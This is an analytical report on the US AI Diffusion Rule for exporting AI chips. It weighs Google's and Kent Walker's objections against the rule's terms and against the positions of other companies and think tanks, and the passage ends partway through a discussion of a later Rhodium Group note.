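# Kent Walker and Google on US export controls for AI chips and the AI Diffusion Rule

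## How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked for a US cloud company

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that would have limited how many advanced AI chips companies could send to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Google objected that the rule put disproportionate burdens on US cloud companies, which rent out computing from their own data centres. Nobody had to comply with the rule in the end. BIS told its enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

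Kent Walker is president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He heads the company's legal and public-policy work, so he is usually the executive who puts its case to governments. The rule mattered a good deal to Google because the company runs data centres in many countries and fills them partly with its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Barath Harithas mentions a Google plan for three gigawatts of data centres in Saudi Arabia, one of the countries whose chip imports the rule would have capped.

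Under export control law, a company that ships its own chips to its own building abroad is exporting them, even if no sale takes place. The rule's threshold was based on a chip's performance, regardless of who designed it, so Google could not have avoided the limits by using its own chips instead of Nvidia's.

### From controls on China to controls on everyone

An export control is a law that requires the government's permission, usually a licence, to send a listed item abroad. US controls can also cover goods made abroad with American technology, so BIS can require a licence for a chip that a Taiwanese plant makes with American tools or software. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It feared that China would use the chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the chip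 controls to other countries it considered risky, and to any company with its headquarters or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever that company operated.

Two gaps remained. One was that Chinese companies could buy chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, cites press reports that they had done so. The other was that a developer in China could rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet without importing any. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes this remote access as a loophole that had troubled BIS's drafters for several years.

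The earlier controls treated even a few chips as dangerous in certain hands, while the new rule focused on large quantities. BIS had concluded that a cluster of chips large enough to train the most advanced AI models was a security concern almost anywhere abroad, because thieves or smugglers could obtain the chips or the finished model. It therefore wanted the largest training clusters to be in the United States and in allied countries with strong export controls. It also argued that spreading the technology more slowly, in stages, would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the next one spread worldwide.

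In explaining the rule, BIS conceded that foreign companies need large numbers of chips for the world to get the full benefit of AI, and that American developers may have to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. Much of the rule's complexity comes from trying to allow for both.

### Licences, tiers and caps

By default, the rule required a licence for every export of an advanced AI chip to any country, including allies. The rest of the rule set out how a company could get a licence or avoid needing one.

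The requirement covered chips whose "total processing performance", a measure that combines speed with the numerical precision of the calculations, reached 4,800. The threshold was 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their silicon area. Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, scores a little under 16,000. Analysts restate the limits in H100-equivalents because the official units are unfamiliar to most people.

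BIS sorted the world into three groups, which lawyers and analysts call tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which remained under the existing near-total bar. Tier 2 was everyone else. CSIS points out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen, and left Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO members, out of Tier 1.

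Buyers in Tier 1 could generally get chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate about how they would use them. But the location of the buyer's headquarters also counted, so a data centre in Germany that belonged to an Indian company did not qualify for this exception.

For each Tier 2 country, BIS set a ceiling of 790 million units of processing performance, which CSIS converts to 49,901 H100-equivalents. The ceiling applied to the total for 2025 to 2027 rather than to each year. BIS would presume in favour of applications below the ceiling and had a policy of denying those above it. Because BIS fixed the ceiling in units of performance, the number of chips it allowed would fall as chips improved. The same ceiling would allow about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 13,000 of the later GB300.

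The country cap also created a queue. Each application needed a purchase order or an equivalent contract, though the order could be conditional on the licence. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin and Harithas predict that companies would apply early, with unsettled orders, to hold a place. They also doubt that BIS had a fair way to divide the rest of a quota among competing applicants.

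A buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million units a year, or 1,699 H100-equivalents, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country's cap. The limit applied to the buyer's whole corporate group, and the buyer certified that it was under the limit. Lin and Harithas point out that a company that had used up its allowance could get a second company to order for it, and the exporter would probably never know.

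A government could raise its country's cap, up to double, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. This gave Washington leverage, because a Tier 2 government that wanted more computing power had a reason to negotiate over its own export controls and its companies' ties to China. Harithas considers this a central purpose of the rule, and the text supports him, since BIS asked licence applicants who wanted more than the cap allowed to name foreign officials with whom it could open talks.

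### The two approval programmes

For a company of Google's size, "validated end user" status would have mattered most, because neither the cap nor the small-order exception would have been much use. Under this status, BIS approves a company in advance, and the company then receives chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule split an existing validated end user programme for data centres into a universal version and a national one.

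Companies with headquarters in Tier 1 could apply for universal approval. One authorisation covered data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, and BIS committed to deciding on a complete application within 30 days "as appropriate". Once approved, the company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new site. The owner of the chips had to apply, even if someone else owned the building. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed universal approval too.

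In exchange, the company would have accepted limits on where it could locate its computing power. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such limits in the US export regulations.

A company needed a separate national authorisation for each country. Each authorisation capped the company at about 40,000 H100-equivalents in that country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose those figures to keep each approved company roughly a year behind the cluster size that the most advanced models would need. Applicants for national authorisation also had to submit a list of current and potential customers, which applicants for universal authorisation did not.

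The conditions for both programmes run to 19 numbered paragraphs. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, an approved company had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment, and that it had no ties to the Chinese military. It had to report twice a year on the chips in each facility. Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server core could have no windows, and the company needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Harithas argues that the large cloud companies already routinely did much of this, while a new applicant from a Tier 2 country would have had to put it in place.

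BIS issued these provisions as an interim final rule, which has legal force before the public has commented on it. Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025, the day the comment period closed. The most demanding security conditions, on data-centre standards, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting, had a deadline of 15 January 2026.

### Model weights and rented computing

The rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can strip out its safeguards. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published them) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations, with a presumption of denial for recipients based outside Tier 1. Published weights were exempt, and so were the weights of any closed model less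 capable than the best published one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved.

An exception would have let Google and other companies based in Tier 1 countries keep controlled model weights at facilities in Tier 2 countries, provided the facilities met the security conditions. Customers abroad could have kept using the models over the internet, since the rule put no new restriction on that.

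The rule added a "red flag" for cloud companies generally, a formal warning about suspicious circumstances. If a cloud company helped to train a model above the threshold for a customer with headquarters or a parent outside Tier 1, BIS would see a "substantial risk" that the weights would be exported illegally and that the cloud company had aided the violation. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. The warning applied to developers from Brazil or India as well as China, and the rule did not forbid cloud companies to serve Chinese customers.

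Companies with validated status faced stricter limits. They needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model for any customer based outside Tier 1, or to train their own at a site outside Tier 1. They could still rent out chips for running finished models, and could fine-tune a controlled model if this used no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training. Tier 1 companies that bought chips under the licence exception had to sign a similar promise about training models for customers outside Tier 1.

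The provisions therefore covered more customers than the loophole about China would suggest, but fewer services. They would not have stopped a Chinese developer from renting American chips to train a model below the threshold or to run a model it already had.

### A company with a million chips

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, a US cloud company with universal approval and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents could have placed no more than 50 per cent of its computing power outside the United States, so at least 500,000 would have had to stay at home. It could have placed no more than 25 per cent outside Tier 1, which meant at most 250,000 across all of Tier 2, and no more than 7 per cent, or 70,000, in any single Tier 2 country, such as Malaysia. To use its whole Tier 2 allowance, the company would have had to spread it over at least four countries.

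Because these limits are shares, they grow with the company. If it adds 100,000 H100-equivalents in Ohio, its allowance in each Tier 2 country rises by 7,000. A company already at its limit in Malaysia must add about 133,000 elsewhere before it can add 10,000 there.

A company without approval needs a licence for anything beyond a small order. Unlike chips for approved companies, chips under such a licence count against the host country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. If the company wants 40,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and other buyers have already taken 30,000, only 19,901 are left, and a rival may get those first.

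| Company | Must keep in the US | Most it could place in all of Tier 2 | Most it could place in one Tier 2 country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal approval, owns 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |
| Universal approval, owns 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 14,000 |
| National approval | No set share | A separate limit for each approved country | About 100,000 at the end of 2025, about 320,000 in 2027 |
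| No approval | No set share | Whatever is left under each country's cap | Whatever is left of 49,901, plus small orders |

*All figures are in H100-equivalents.*

The rule also required BIS to presume in favour of applications from companies with headquarters in Tier 1, but it is unclear whether an unapproved company would still have benefited from that presumption once a country's cap was full.

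The third row of the table shows that a company with national approval could have held more chips in one Tier 2 country than the American company with a million chips and universal approval. Gibson Dunn and CSIS describe the national programme as the route for Tier 2 companies, but BIS's wording is broader. It opens the programme, "with certain limitations", to companies based anywhere outside Tier 3. On its face, that could include an American company willing to apply country by country.

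## What Google objected to, and whether US cloud companies bore the heavier burden

Google objected to the AI Diffusion Rule in March 2025, two months after the rule came out. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025), submitted on 13 March to advise the Trump administration on its planned AI Action Plan, refers to "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". No January statement by Google about the rule has been found.

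Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said in a Bloomberg interview from Davos on 21 January that heads of state had told her they would rather work with Washington but would go ahead without it. The article, *Alphabet CIO Porat Warns US Lead Over China on AI Not Guaranteed*, mentioned the new chip limits as background but did not quote her on them. She criticised the rule on 28 February at the 2025 Economic Summit of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). SIEPR's *Google's 'radical rethink'* reports that she called it "befuddling" and warned that countries without access to American technology would find an alternative. Her complaint was about those countries and did not include the burden on cloud companies.

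The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a trade association, had raised that burden in January, on the day BIS released the rule. It objected to the rule's "stringent requirements on U.S. cloud service providers and data centers" and argued that these and the caps would probably make American companies less competitive abroad and could help the rivals BIS wanted to hold back. CCIA's 2025 comments on the American AI Exports Program list Google as a member, and Google's wording in March was similar. But membership does not show that Google wrote or approved the January statement, so it cannot be treated as the company's own objection.

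Google published a short blog post alongside the submission on 13 March. Investing.com's *Google suggests policy reforms to secure U.S. as AI powerhouse* (2025) attributed the post's message to Kent Walker. The post asked for export controls that protect national security while still letting America provide AI services abroad, but it did not name the AI Diffusion Rule. No individual signed the submission, so the claim of disproportionate burdens is Google's, and Walker is connected to it because he presented the submission to the public.

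### Two paragraphs on export controls

Most of the 12-page submission is about energy, copyright, government procurement and foreign AI laws. In its two paragraphs on export controls, Google accepted that controls can do a lot for national security, provided they target the most pertinent risks and support "legitimate market access for U.S. businesses".

Google's charge is more cautious than it sounds when quoted alone. Google wrote that the previous administration's AI export rules, including the Diffusion Rule, "may undermine" the new administration's economic goals by imposing disproportionate burdens. This criticism also covers the earlier chip controls, and Google did not say which rules or provisions it meant. It supported the security goals but was concerned that the effects "may be counterproductive", and did not explain how.

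Google also did not say what the burdens were disproportionate to. It could have meant that they outweighed the gain in security, or that they were heavier than those on foreign competitors. The second reading is more likely, because Google went on to ask the government to avoid "undue competitive disadvantages for U.S. companies".

Google's requests were milder than its complaint. It wanted the government to fund and modernise BIS, partly by giving it AI tools to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers. But Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* reported in April that the administration had decided to cut the agency's budget for the year by 10.5 per cent. Google also asked for faster licensing, more work with other governments on compliance, and attention to more than hardware limits. It argued that export controls worked best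 alongside a strategy for building energy supply and infrastructure at home.

The government could have done all of this with the rule still in force. In the submission, Google did not ask for repeal, higher caps or a change of tier for any country, though Fortune (2025), comparing the large AI companies' proposals, may well be right that Google did not like the rule "at all".

Google did not estimate what the rule would cost it in compliance spending, lost customers or cancelled data centres. It gave figures on other subjects, such as a projected rise of nearly 40 gigawatts in data-centre power demand between 2024 and 2026. It promised a more detailed analysis of the rule by 15 May, the last day for comments.

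It is unclear whether Google ever filed that analysis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) docket, BIS-2025-0001, had 67 comments by 16 May, but that number does not show who sent them, and Google does not appear to have published an analysis elsewhere. BIS gave up on enforcing the rule that month, which would have removed much of the reason to finish one.

### Where American cloud companies were worse off

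Google gave no details, so its claim can only be judged by the terms of the rule. The claim is true when US cloud companies are compared with some competitors, but not with others.

The best evidence that US cloud companies bore the heavier burden is the requirement to keep half of a company's computing power in the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), or SIA, which represents American chip companies, pointed out in its comment to BIS that this requirement applied to holders of universal approval with headquarters in the United States. A French or Japanese cloud company with the same approval would not have had to meet it.

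SIA added that the rule restricted growth abroad without helping companies build at home. This would have mattered to Google, which described a potential lack of new energy supply as "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term. If a company already at the 50 per cent limit could not get power for a new site in Virginia, it would also have had to postpone one in Finland, even if Finland had electricity to spare.

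The limit may not have stopped anyone in 2025. In *Winning the AI race*, his Senate testimony that May, Microsoft's president Brad Smith put the company's spending on AI infrastructure at more than $80 billion for the fiscal year, with more than half of it in the United States. The figure includes land and electricity as well as chips, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Microsoft was building in about the proportion the rule required. Google's submission has no comparable figure.

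Some politicians considered the requirement a benefit of the rule. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought the rule too complicated, but they asked the administration to make sure its replacement kept the incentives for companies to hold most of their computing power at home (Warren and Rounds, 2025).

Few of Google's large competitors would have gained from the rule's different treatment of American and allied companies, since Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are American and Alibaba and Huawei are Chinese. A leading local company in a Tier 2 country was a more realistic threat. An American company limited to keeping 7 per cent of its computing power in India would have needed about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide to match what an Indian company with national approval could have held there by 2027, unless BIS let it seek national approval too.

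Chinese cloud companies could not legally buy the American chips at all, a much heavier restriction than anything Google faced. But the rule could not limit what they built in Malaysia or Egypt with Chinese chips. SIA argued that foreign cloud companies were already expanding in emerging markets, citing press reports about Alibaba's new AI products for overseas customers and a Huawei data centre in Egypt. The Huawei report dates from May 2024, eight months before the rule, so it shows that American companies already had competition, but not that the rule would have made it worse.

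The security and reporting duties are harder to judge. Oracle's Ken Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, objected most strongly to FedRAMP High, the government security standard for approved data centres. Oracle had gone through certification, and Glueck wrote that most commercial data centres, even inside the United States, do not meet the standard and have no reason to. He argued that extending it worldwide would "fundamentally change the economics" of building data centres.

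This seems to contradict Harithas, who thought that the large cloud companies already did much of what BIS was asking. Both could be right, since a company can run certified data centres for the US government and ordinary ones for everybody else. Google would have known how to meet the standard, but it might still have had to upgrade a lot of buildings. The CSIS analysts also considered the compliance burden significant for both exporters and data centres, but they did not find that it fell more heavily on American companies.

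According to an article in the National Law Review, the "red flag" about training models for foreign customers in effect restricted what cloud providers could do. Chipmakers had no equivalent duty. But the red flag applied to cloud companies generally, so it supports Google's point about cloud providers more than its point about US companies.

### Where they were better off

Universal approval made it much simpler for the large American companies to build abroad than for a cloud company from India or the Gulf. When the rule came out, the Associated Press reported that the major cloud providers could probably still build more AI data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biden administration announces new AI chip export controls* (2025).

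SIA went much further, writing that the programme "appears to be designed to create a global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, to the detriment of smaller American ones. SIA's members had a motive to object, because they sell chips and would rather have many customers than a few powerful ones. But the details of the rule mostly support SIA's claim.

Companies without approval had to share each country's cap, and SIA described several ways it could run out. A single large cloud company could use all of it. A replacement for a broken chip could count as an extra chip. Under a companion rule that BIS issued days later, unfinished chips could count again at each stage of production as they moved between countries. A country with a large chip-packaging industry might therefore use up its cap on chips that did not yet work.

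A company with universal approval would have avoided these problems in its own data centres, because its chips did not count towards the cap, but a small American cloud company would have faced all of them. If any American cloud companies bore a disproportionate burden, it was the small ones rather than Google.

Glueck complained that the rule's supporters inside the government made a similar point in its favour, claiming to be protecting the largest American cloud companies from global competition. He rejected the help: "we don't need a ride, we need government to get out of the way". The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) listed promoting American products as one of the rule's three priorities, along with controlling the technology and gaining leverage in deals with other countries.

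The rule would have made Google's expansion more expensive and more restricted, but it would have done more damage to most of the companies that might have taken Google's customers. The exceptions were approved companies from allied countries, national champions in their own markets, and companies that could manage without American chips. Google may have had the last group in mind, but it did not say so or offer evidence that customers were ready to switch.

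### Oracle, Microsoft and TechNet

Oracle opposed the rule outright, and Glueck predicted that it would be one of the most destructive regulations ever to hit the American technology industry. He accepted the need for controls on weapons work and on the development of the most advanced models. But he thought BIS should concentrate on the few data centres that are big enough for such models and use too much electricity to hide. He also raised practical questions that he thought BIS had left open, such as how the rule would treat a bank that hosts a cloud company's equipment in its own building.

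Some of his complaints did not apply to the published rule. On 5 January, eight days before the release, he criticised a compliance period of 60 days, but BIS allowed 120. He also claimed that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80 per cent. That is difficult to believe, because the rule left buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries largely free to purchase what they wanted.

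Microsoft was much calmer. Smith said on 13 January that the company could "comply fully with this rule's high security standards" and still serve its customers around the world. On 27 February he published a blog post criticising the rule. Bernard (2025), reporting for eWeek, described his concern that limits on Tier 2 countries would weaken relations with allies and benefit China's AI industry.

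The two statements are compatible, although they look like a reversal. Smith was confident that Microsoft could meet the security conditions but worried about customers in countries with caps. According to Fortune, Microsoft wanted more countries in Tier 1 and more resources for BIS to enforce the security requirements. It hoped this would stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips from small data-centre operators in Asia and the Middle East that ask few questions about their customers.

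By May, Smith was asking the administration to remove the quantity limits but keep the security standards. He told the Senate that customers in countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates feared losing access to American technology and might turn to alternatives. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, so it had a lot to lose from the quantity limits. The security standards would also have cost it money, but many of its smaller competitors could not have met them.

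Microsoft's position weakens part of Google's case. The two companies are similar in size and business, and Microsoft was prepared to accept the security duties permanently. If Google meant that those duties were the disproportionate burden, it needed to explain why it could not meet them when Microsoft could. If Google meant the limits on where it could build, Microsoft largely agreed and had made the argument more clearly. Of the four companies that Fortune compared, only Google complained mainly about the burden on cloud providers. OpenAI, like Microsoft, concentrated on moving more countries into the top tier.

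TechNet, an association of technology executives, took a position between Oracle's and Microsoft's. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), sent to the commerce secretary on 20 March, TechNet complained that exporters would have to add up sales data from around the world, including their foreign competitors' sales. It also warned that untested licensing requirements could disrupt American companies' expansion abroad. But it wanted to keep several parts of the rule, including the exceptions for buyers in allied countries and for chip manufacturing, and the flexibility on small purchases. Like Google, it asked the government to give BIS enough resources. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, signed the letter alone and named no member companies, so it is not evidence of Google's views.

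## Walker's argument from competition with China

Google's complaint about burdens on American cloud companies is stronger if those burdens would have helped China. Kent Walker has warned about China's progress in AI since at least 2024, but he does not appear to have criticised the AI Diffusion Rule by name. Most of his articles and interviews about China do not mention export policy.

### The steps of the argument

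Walker has not set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from what he wrote and said between 2024 and July 2025, it runs roughly like this:

1. The country that leads in the most important technologies of a century leads the world in that century.
2. AI is now such a technology, and the American lead in it is narrow.
3. Keeping the lead depends on putting AI to wide use as well as inventing it.
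4. The government should therefore use trade and export policy to help American companies build the data centres and platforms that other countries use.

In an opinion article for Fox News in January 2025, Walker wrote that Britain had led the world for a century on coal and steam power, and America for another on electrification, materials science and mass production. He said AI gave America a chance to lead again, though he called its leadership "narrow". He mostly asked for domestic policies, such as consistent laws across the states, faster government purchasing and more research. He also wanted American technology to become "a global standard", but he did not mention export controls, even though BIS released the rule that month.

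Walker had made a milder version of the case in *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, a 2024 essay for the Aspen Institute. He thought America and its allies led in some AI fields and trailed in others, with rivals "hot on our heels". He compared the urgency to that of the 1960s space race and asked for light, consistent regulation. Again, he did not mention exports, although BIS had been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022.

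The fourth step comes from a post on Google's blog on 29 January 2025, 16 days after BIS released the rule. Walker asked for "strategic approaches to trade and export policies" that would help American firms outcompete China in building "the data centers and platforms used by people around the world". He did not name the rule. He may well have had it in mind, but the sentence could also be about tariffs or export subsidies.

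The weakest part of the argument is the move from the third step to the fourth. In July 2025, on a panel recorded in the Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025), Walker cited Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* for the idea that spreading a technology through a country's own economy matters as much as inventing it. His evidence was that 200,000 Chinese companies and about 600 million Chinese people were using AI, and that America had invented televisions and colour printers that other countries now make. This is a good reason to get more Americans using AI, but it has little to do with how many chips Google may install in Malaysia.

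Foreign customers can also use American AI without any chips leaving the United States, since a model running in Ohio can answer questions from Brazil. The rule added no restriction on this. To argue from worldwide use of American AI to chip exports, Walker also needed to claim that other countries want the computing power on their own soil and will get it from China if America refuses. His colleague Ruth Porat has come closer to making that claim. At Davos in January 2026, she said that heads of state tell her, "If the US is not here — we will work with China" (Goswami, 2026, *China could fill AI power vacuum, Google’s Porat warns*).

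### How narrow the lead is

Walker did not quantify the "narrow" lead in January 2025, but Porat told Bloomberg at Davos that month that America was "probably a year-plus ahead in models" (*DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs*, 2025). In the same interview, she said the West was ahead in chips and China was level or slightly ahead in what she called the diffusion of basic capabilities.

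By April, Walker's estimate of the US lead was much lower than Porat's. He said on a podcast that the lead had once seemed to be "a couple years" but now looked like "a few months", according to the Washington AI Network's *Google’s Kent Walker Calls for Unified Standards on AI*. The network's summary of the episode does not mention export policy. At Aspen in July he called the race "neck and neck", then said that America was "months ahead" and that China might be ahead in some areas. His language was more alarming than in April, but his estimate was about the same.

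Google's estimate of the American lead probably fell from years to months partly because its earlier estimate was too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If this is right, America has not been "a couple years ahead" at any point since 2023, and the lead did not collapse in the way Walker's remark suggests.

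Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 makes the gap look smaller. According to Business Today (2026), it says the performance gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. This partly fits with Epoch AI's finding, because a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. But Stanford and Epoch AI must be measuring performance differently, because Stanford also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI attributes every frontier model since 2023 to the United States.

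More recent reports still put America ahead. In August 2026 the top American systems scored higher on benchmarks, but Chinese companies were winning customers worldwide with lower prices, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published in late November, said the gap could be up to nine months and listed export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers. Walker was therefore right that the lead is narrow, although it has lasted longer than "neck and neck" might have suggested.

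Walker has said little about China in 2026 and appears to have said nothing in public about chips. In July he told the podcast host Kevin Frazier that light regulation would keep American models at the cutting edge in a "global competition", and he welcomed talks between Washington and Beijing on AI (Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). In an August speech in Singapore, whose chip imports the rule would have capped, he repeated that those who deploy a technology best win technology races, but he did not mention China or export controls (Walker (2026), in *Google at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property*).

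### China's lead in 57 of 64 technologies

Walker's main statistic, which he used in the Fox News article and at Aspen, is that China leads in 57 of 64 key technologies. The United States once led in 60 and now leads in seven. The figures come from the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a government-backed think tank.

He quoted the numbers correctly from ASPI's August 2024 edition, but the tracker counts research papers. For each technology, ASPI takes the most-cited 10 per cent of papers and works out which country produced the most of them over five years. *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, which covers the 2026 update and appeared on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, explains that this measures the intensity of a country's research, not its current level in a technology. ASPI treats research intensity as a sign of where a country will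 be in future.

Walker left this out on both occasions. He told Fox News readers that America "has lost its lead in most key technologies", and at Aspen he described the tracker as a review of who is leading in them. Both audiences would reasonably have assumed he meant products and industries.

In some fields, such as batteries, China's high research ranking matches what has happened in industry. Chinese companies have more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity for making lithium-ion batteries. China also ranks first in research on aircraft engines, but a researcher quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* uses engines as an example of how highly cited papers need not lead to engineering skill or commercial success. Walker mentioned both batteries and engines at Aspen.

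Paper counts are especially likely to mislead in AI, because companies keep many of their best methods secret. Walker himself said at Aspen that Google had once withheld part of a paper on recognising speech at a distance, because others could have used the method for surveillance. In ASPI's 2026 update, China overtook the United States in research on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, yet American companies still had the strongest chatbots that summer.

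The update, in which China leads in 69 of 74 technologies, would have given Walker an even more striking number, but it would not have helped his case on exports. The Strategist blames American governments for spending too little on research, and the American decline began two decades ago, long before BIS restricted AI chips. The statistic supports Walker's call in the Fox News article for modern versions of Bell Labs, AT&T's former research laboratory, much better than it supports a change in export policy.

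### Anthropic's case for the rule

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed with Walker that AI would decide which country leads and that the American lead was at risk, but it reached the opposite conclusion about exports. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS on 29 April, Anthropic asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule, and not to pause it while making changes.

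Anthropic's main reason was that computing power largely determines how capable a model is. Its comment quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint. He estimated that Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power as American ones for the same result, and perhaps four times as much counting their less efficient use of data. Anthropic expected the gap to widen as American chips improved, so that by 2027 a country limited to older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model.

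Anthropic also cited Epoch AI's estimate that American developers were increasing their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese developers threefold. It said export controls had "seemingly" caused the slowdown in China. But it dated the slowdown from late 2021, and BIS did not impose its main chip controls until October 2022, so those controls may have prolonged the slowdown but cannot have started it.

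These arguments support keeping chips from China, which the earlier controls already did. To justify limits on the rest of the world, Anthropic cited smuggling and the risk that data centres would move abroad. Its best example of smuggling was a case in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Singapore was in Tier 2, so the rule would have covered sales there.

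Another of Anthropic's examples was much weaker. It described an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company, but valued them at $12 million, or about $230 each. Anthropic put the price of an H100 at more than $23,000, so these were clearly not advanced AI chips. South Korea was also in Tier 1, where most buyers would not have needed a licence.

On data centres, Anthropic compared AI with solar panels and batteries, which Americans developed before China came to dominate production. It expected foreign governments to attract American companies with subsidies and energy, and argued that there were too few chips and too little power equipment to build at full speed both in America and abroad. The rule's limits would have kept more of the construction in America. Anthropic had an interest in this, since it needs a lot of computing power and was complaining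 that American developers could not get enough.

Anthropic also wanted BIS to lower the limit on orders that needed no licence, then about $40 million for each buyer. It warned in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the next day, that smugglers could make repeated purchases just below the limit.

### The case that limits help China

*The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings published ten days after the rule, makes the argument that Walker's fourth step depends on. It argues that the rule would leave about 150 countries short of American chips, and that they would respond by developing supply chains outside the reach of American law, with closer ties to China. It names Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as countries able to do this.

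It also expected smaller countries to lose out to larger ones, because under the 7 and 25 per cent limits an approved company would probably concentrate on the three biggest Tier 2 markets. American chip companies would sell less and have less to invest in the next generation of chips, which would gradually weaken the industry the rule was supposed to protect.

This argument is more convincing about the long run than about 2025. If demand for chips already exceeded supply, as Anthropic said, a manufacturer that could not sell a chip to India would have sold it to a buyer in Texas and lost little. Brookings also did not mention the exception for small orders, which would have met the needs of many universities and companies in Tier 2.

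Nvidia went further in a statement on the company's blog, where Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would weaken American competitiveness. He offered no figures for either claim. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States and that 17 per cent of its revenue came from China. The company therefore had a lot to lose from any export controls.

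After the government announced that it would rescind the rule, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, made an argument similar to Walker's. He said the race was about "which stack the world runs", meaning whose chips and software, and that export restrictions had only spurred China on (GamesBeat). But Nvidia's and Google's interests differ somewhat, because Nvidia gains if an Indian company fills a data centre with its chips, while Google would rather own the data centre. The rule would have hindered Indian competitors as well as Google.

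### What would settle the dispute

BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody can check directly whether they would have driven countries towards China. The best indirect evidence would be chip orders. Brookings and Nvidia would have a strong case if countries that had trouble getting American chips bought many Chinese ones, while similar countries with easy access did not. The comments heads of state made to Porat are weaker evidence, because a government that wants American chips has good reason to mention China to people who might supply them.

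In August 2026, Semafor described Chinese companies that were winning customers on price, more than a year after the government had abandoned the rule's caps. This supports Walker's view that America has to compete for users abroad, but the rule cannot be why America was losing them.

Walker's argument also depends heavily on whether China had chips to sell. Anthropic reported that only about 20 per cent of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects, and that the newer 910C did about half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. With production like that, China could hardly have supplied 150 other countries in 2025, but it might be able to by 2030.

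Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, estimates how much this matters. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies under two possible American policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large US cloud providers. Under the tighter policy, the US government cracks down on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

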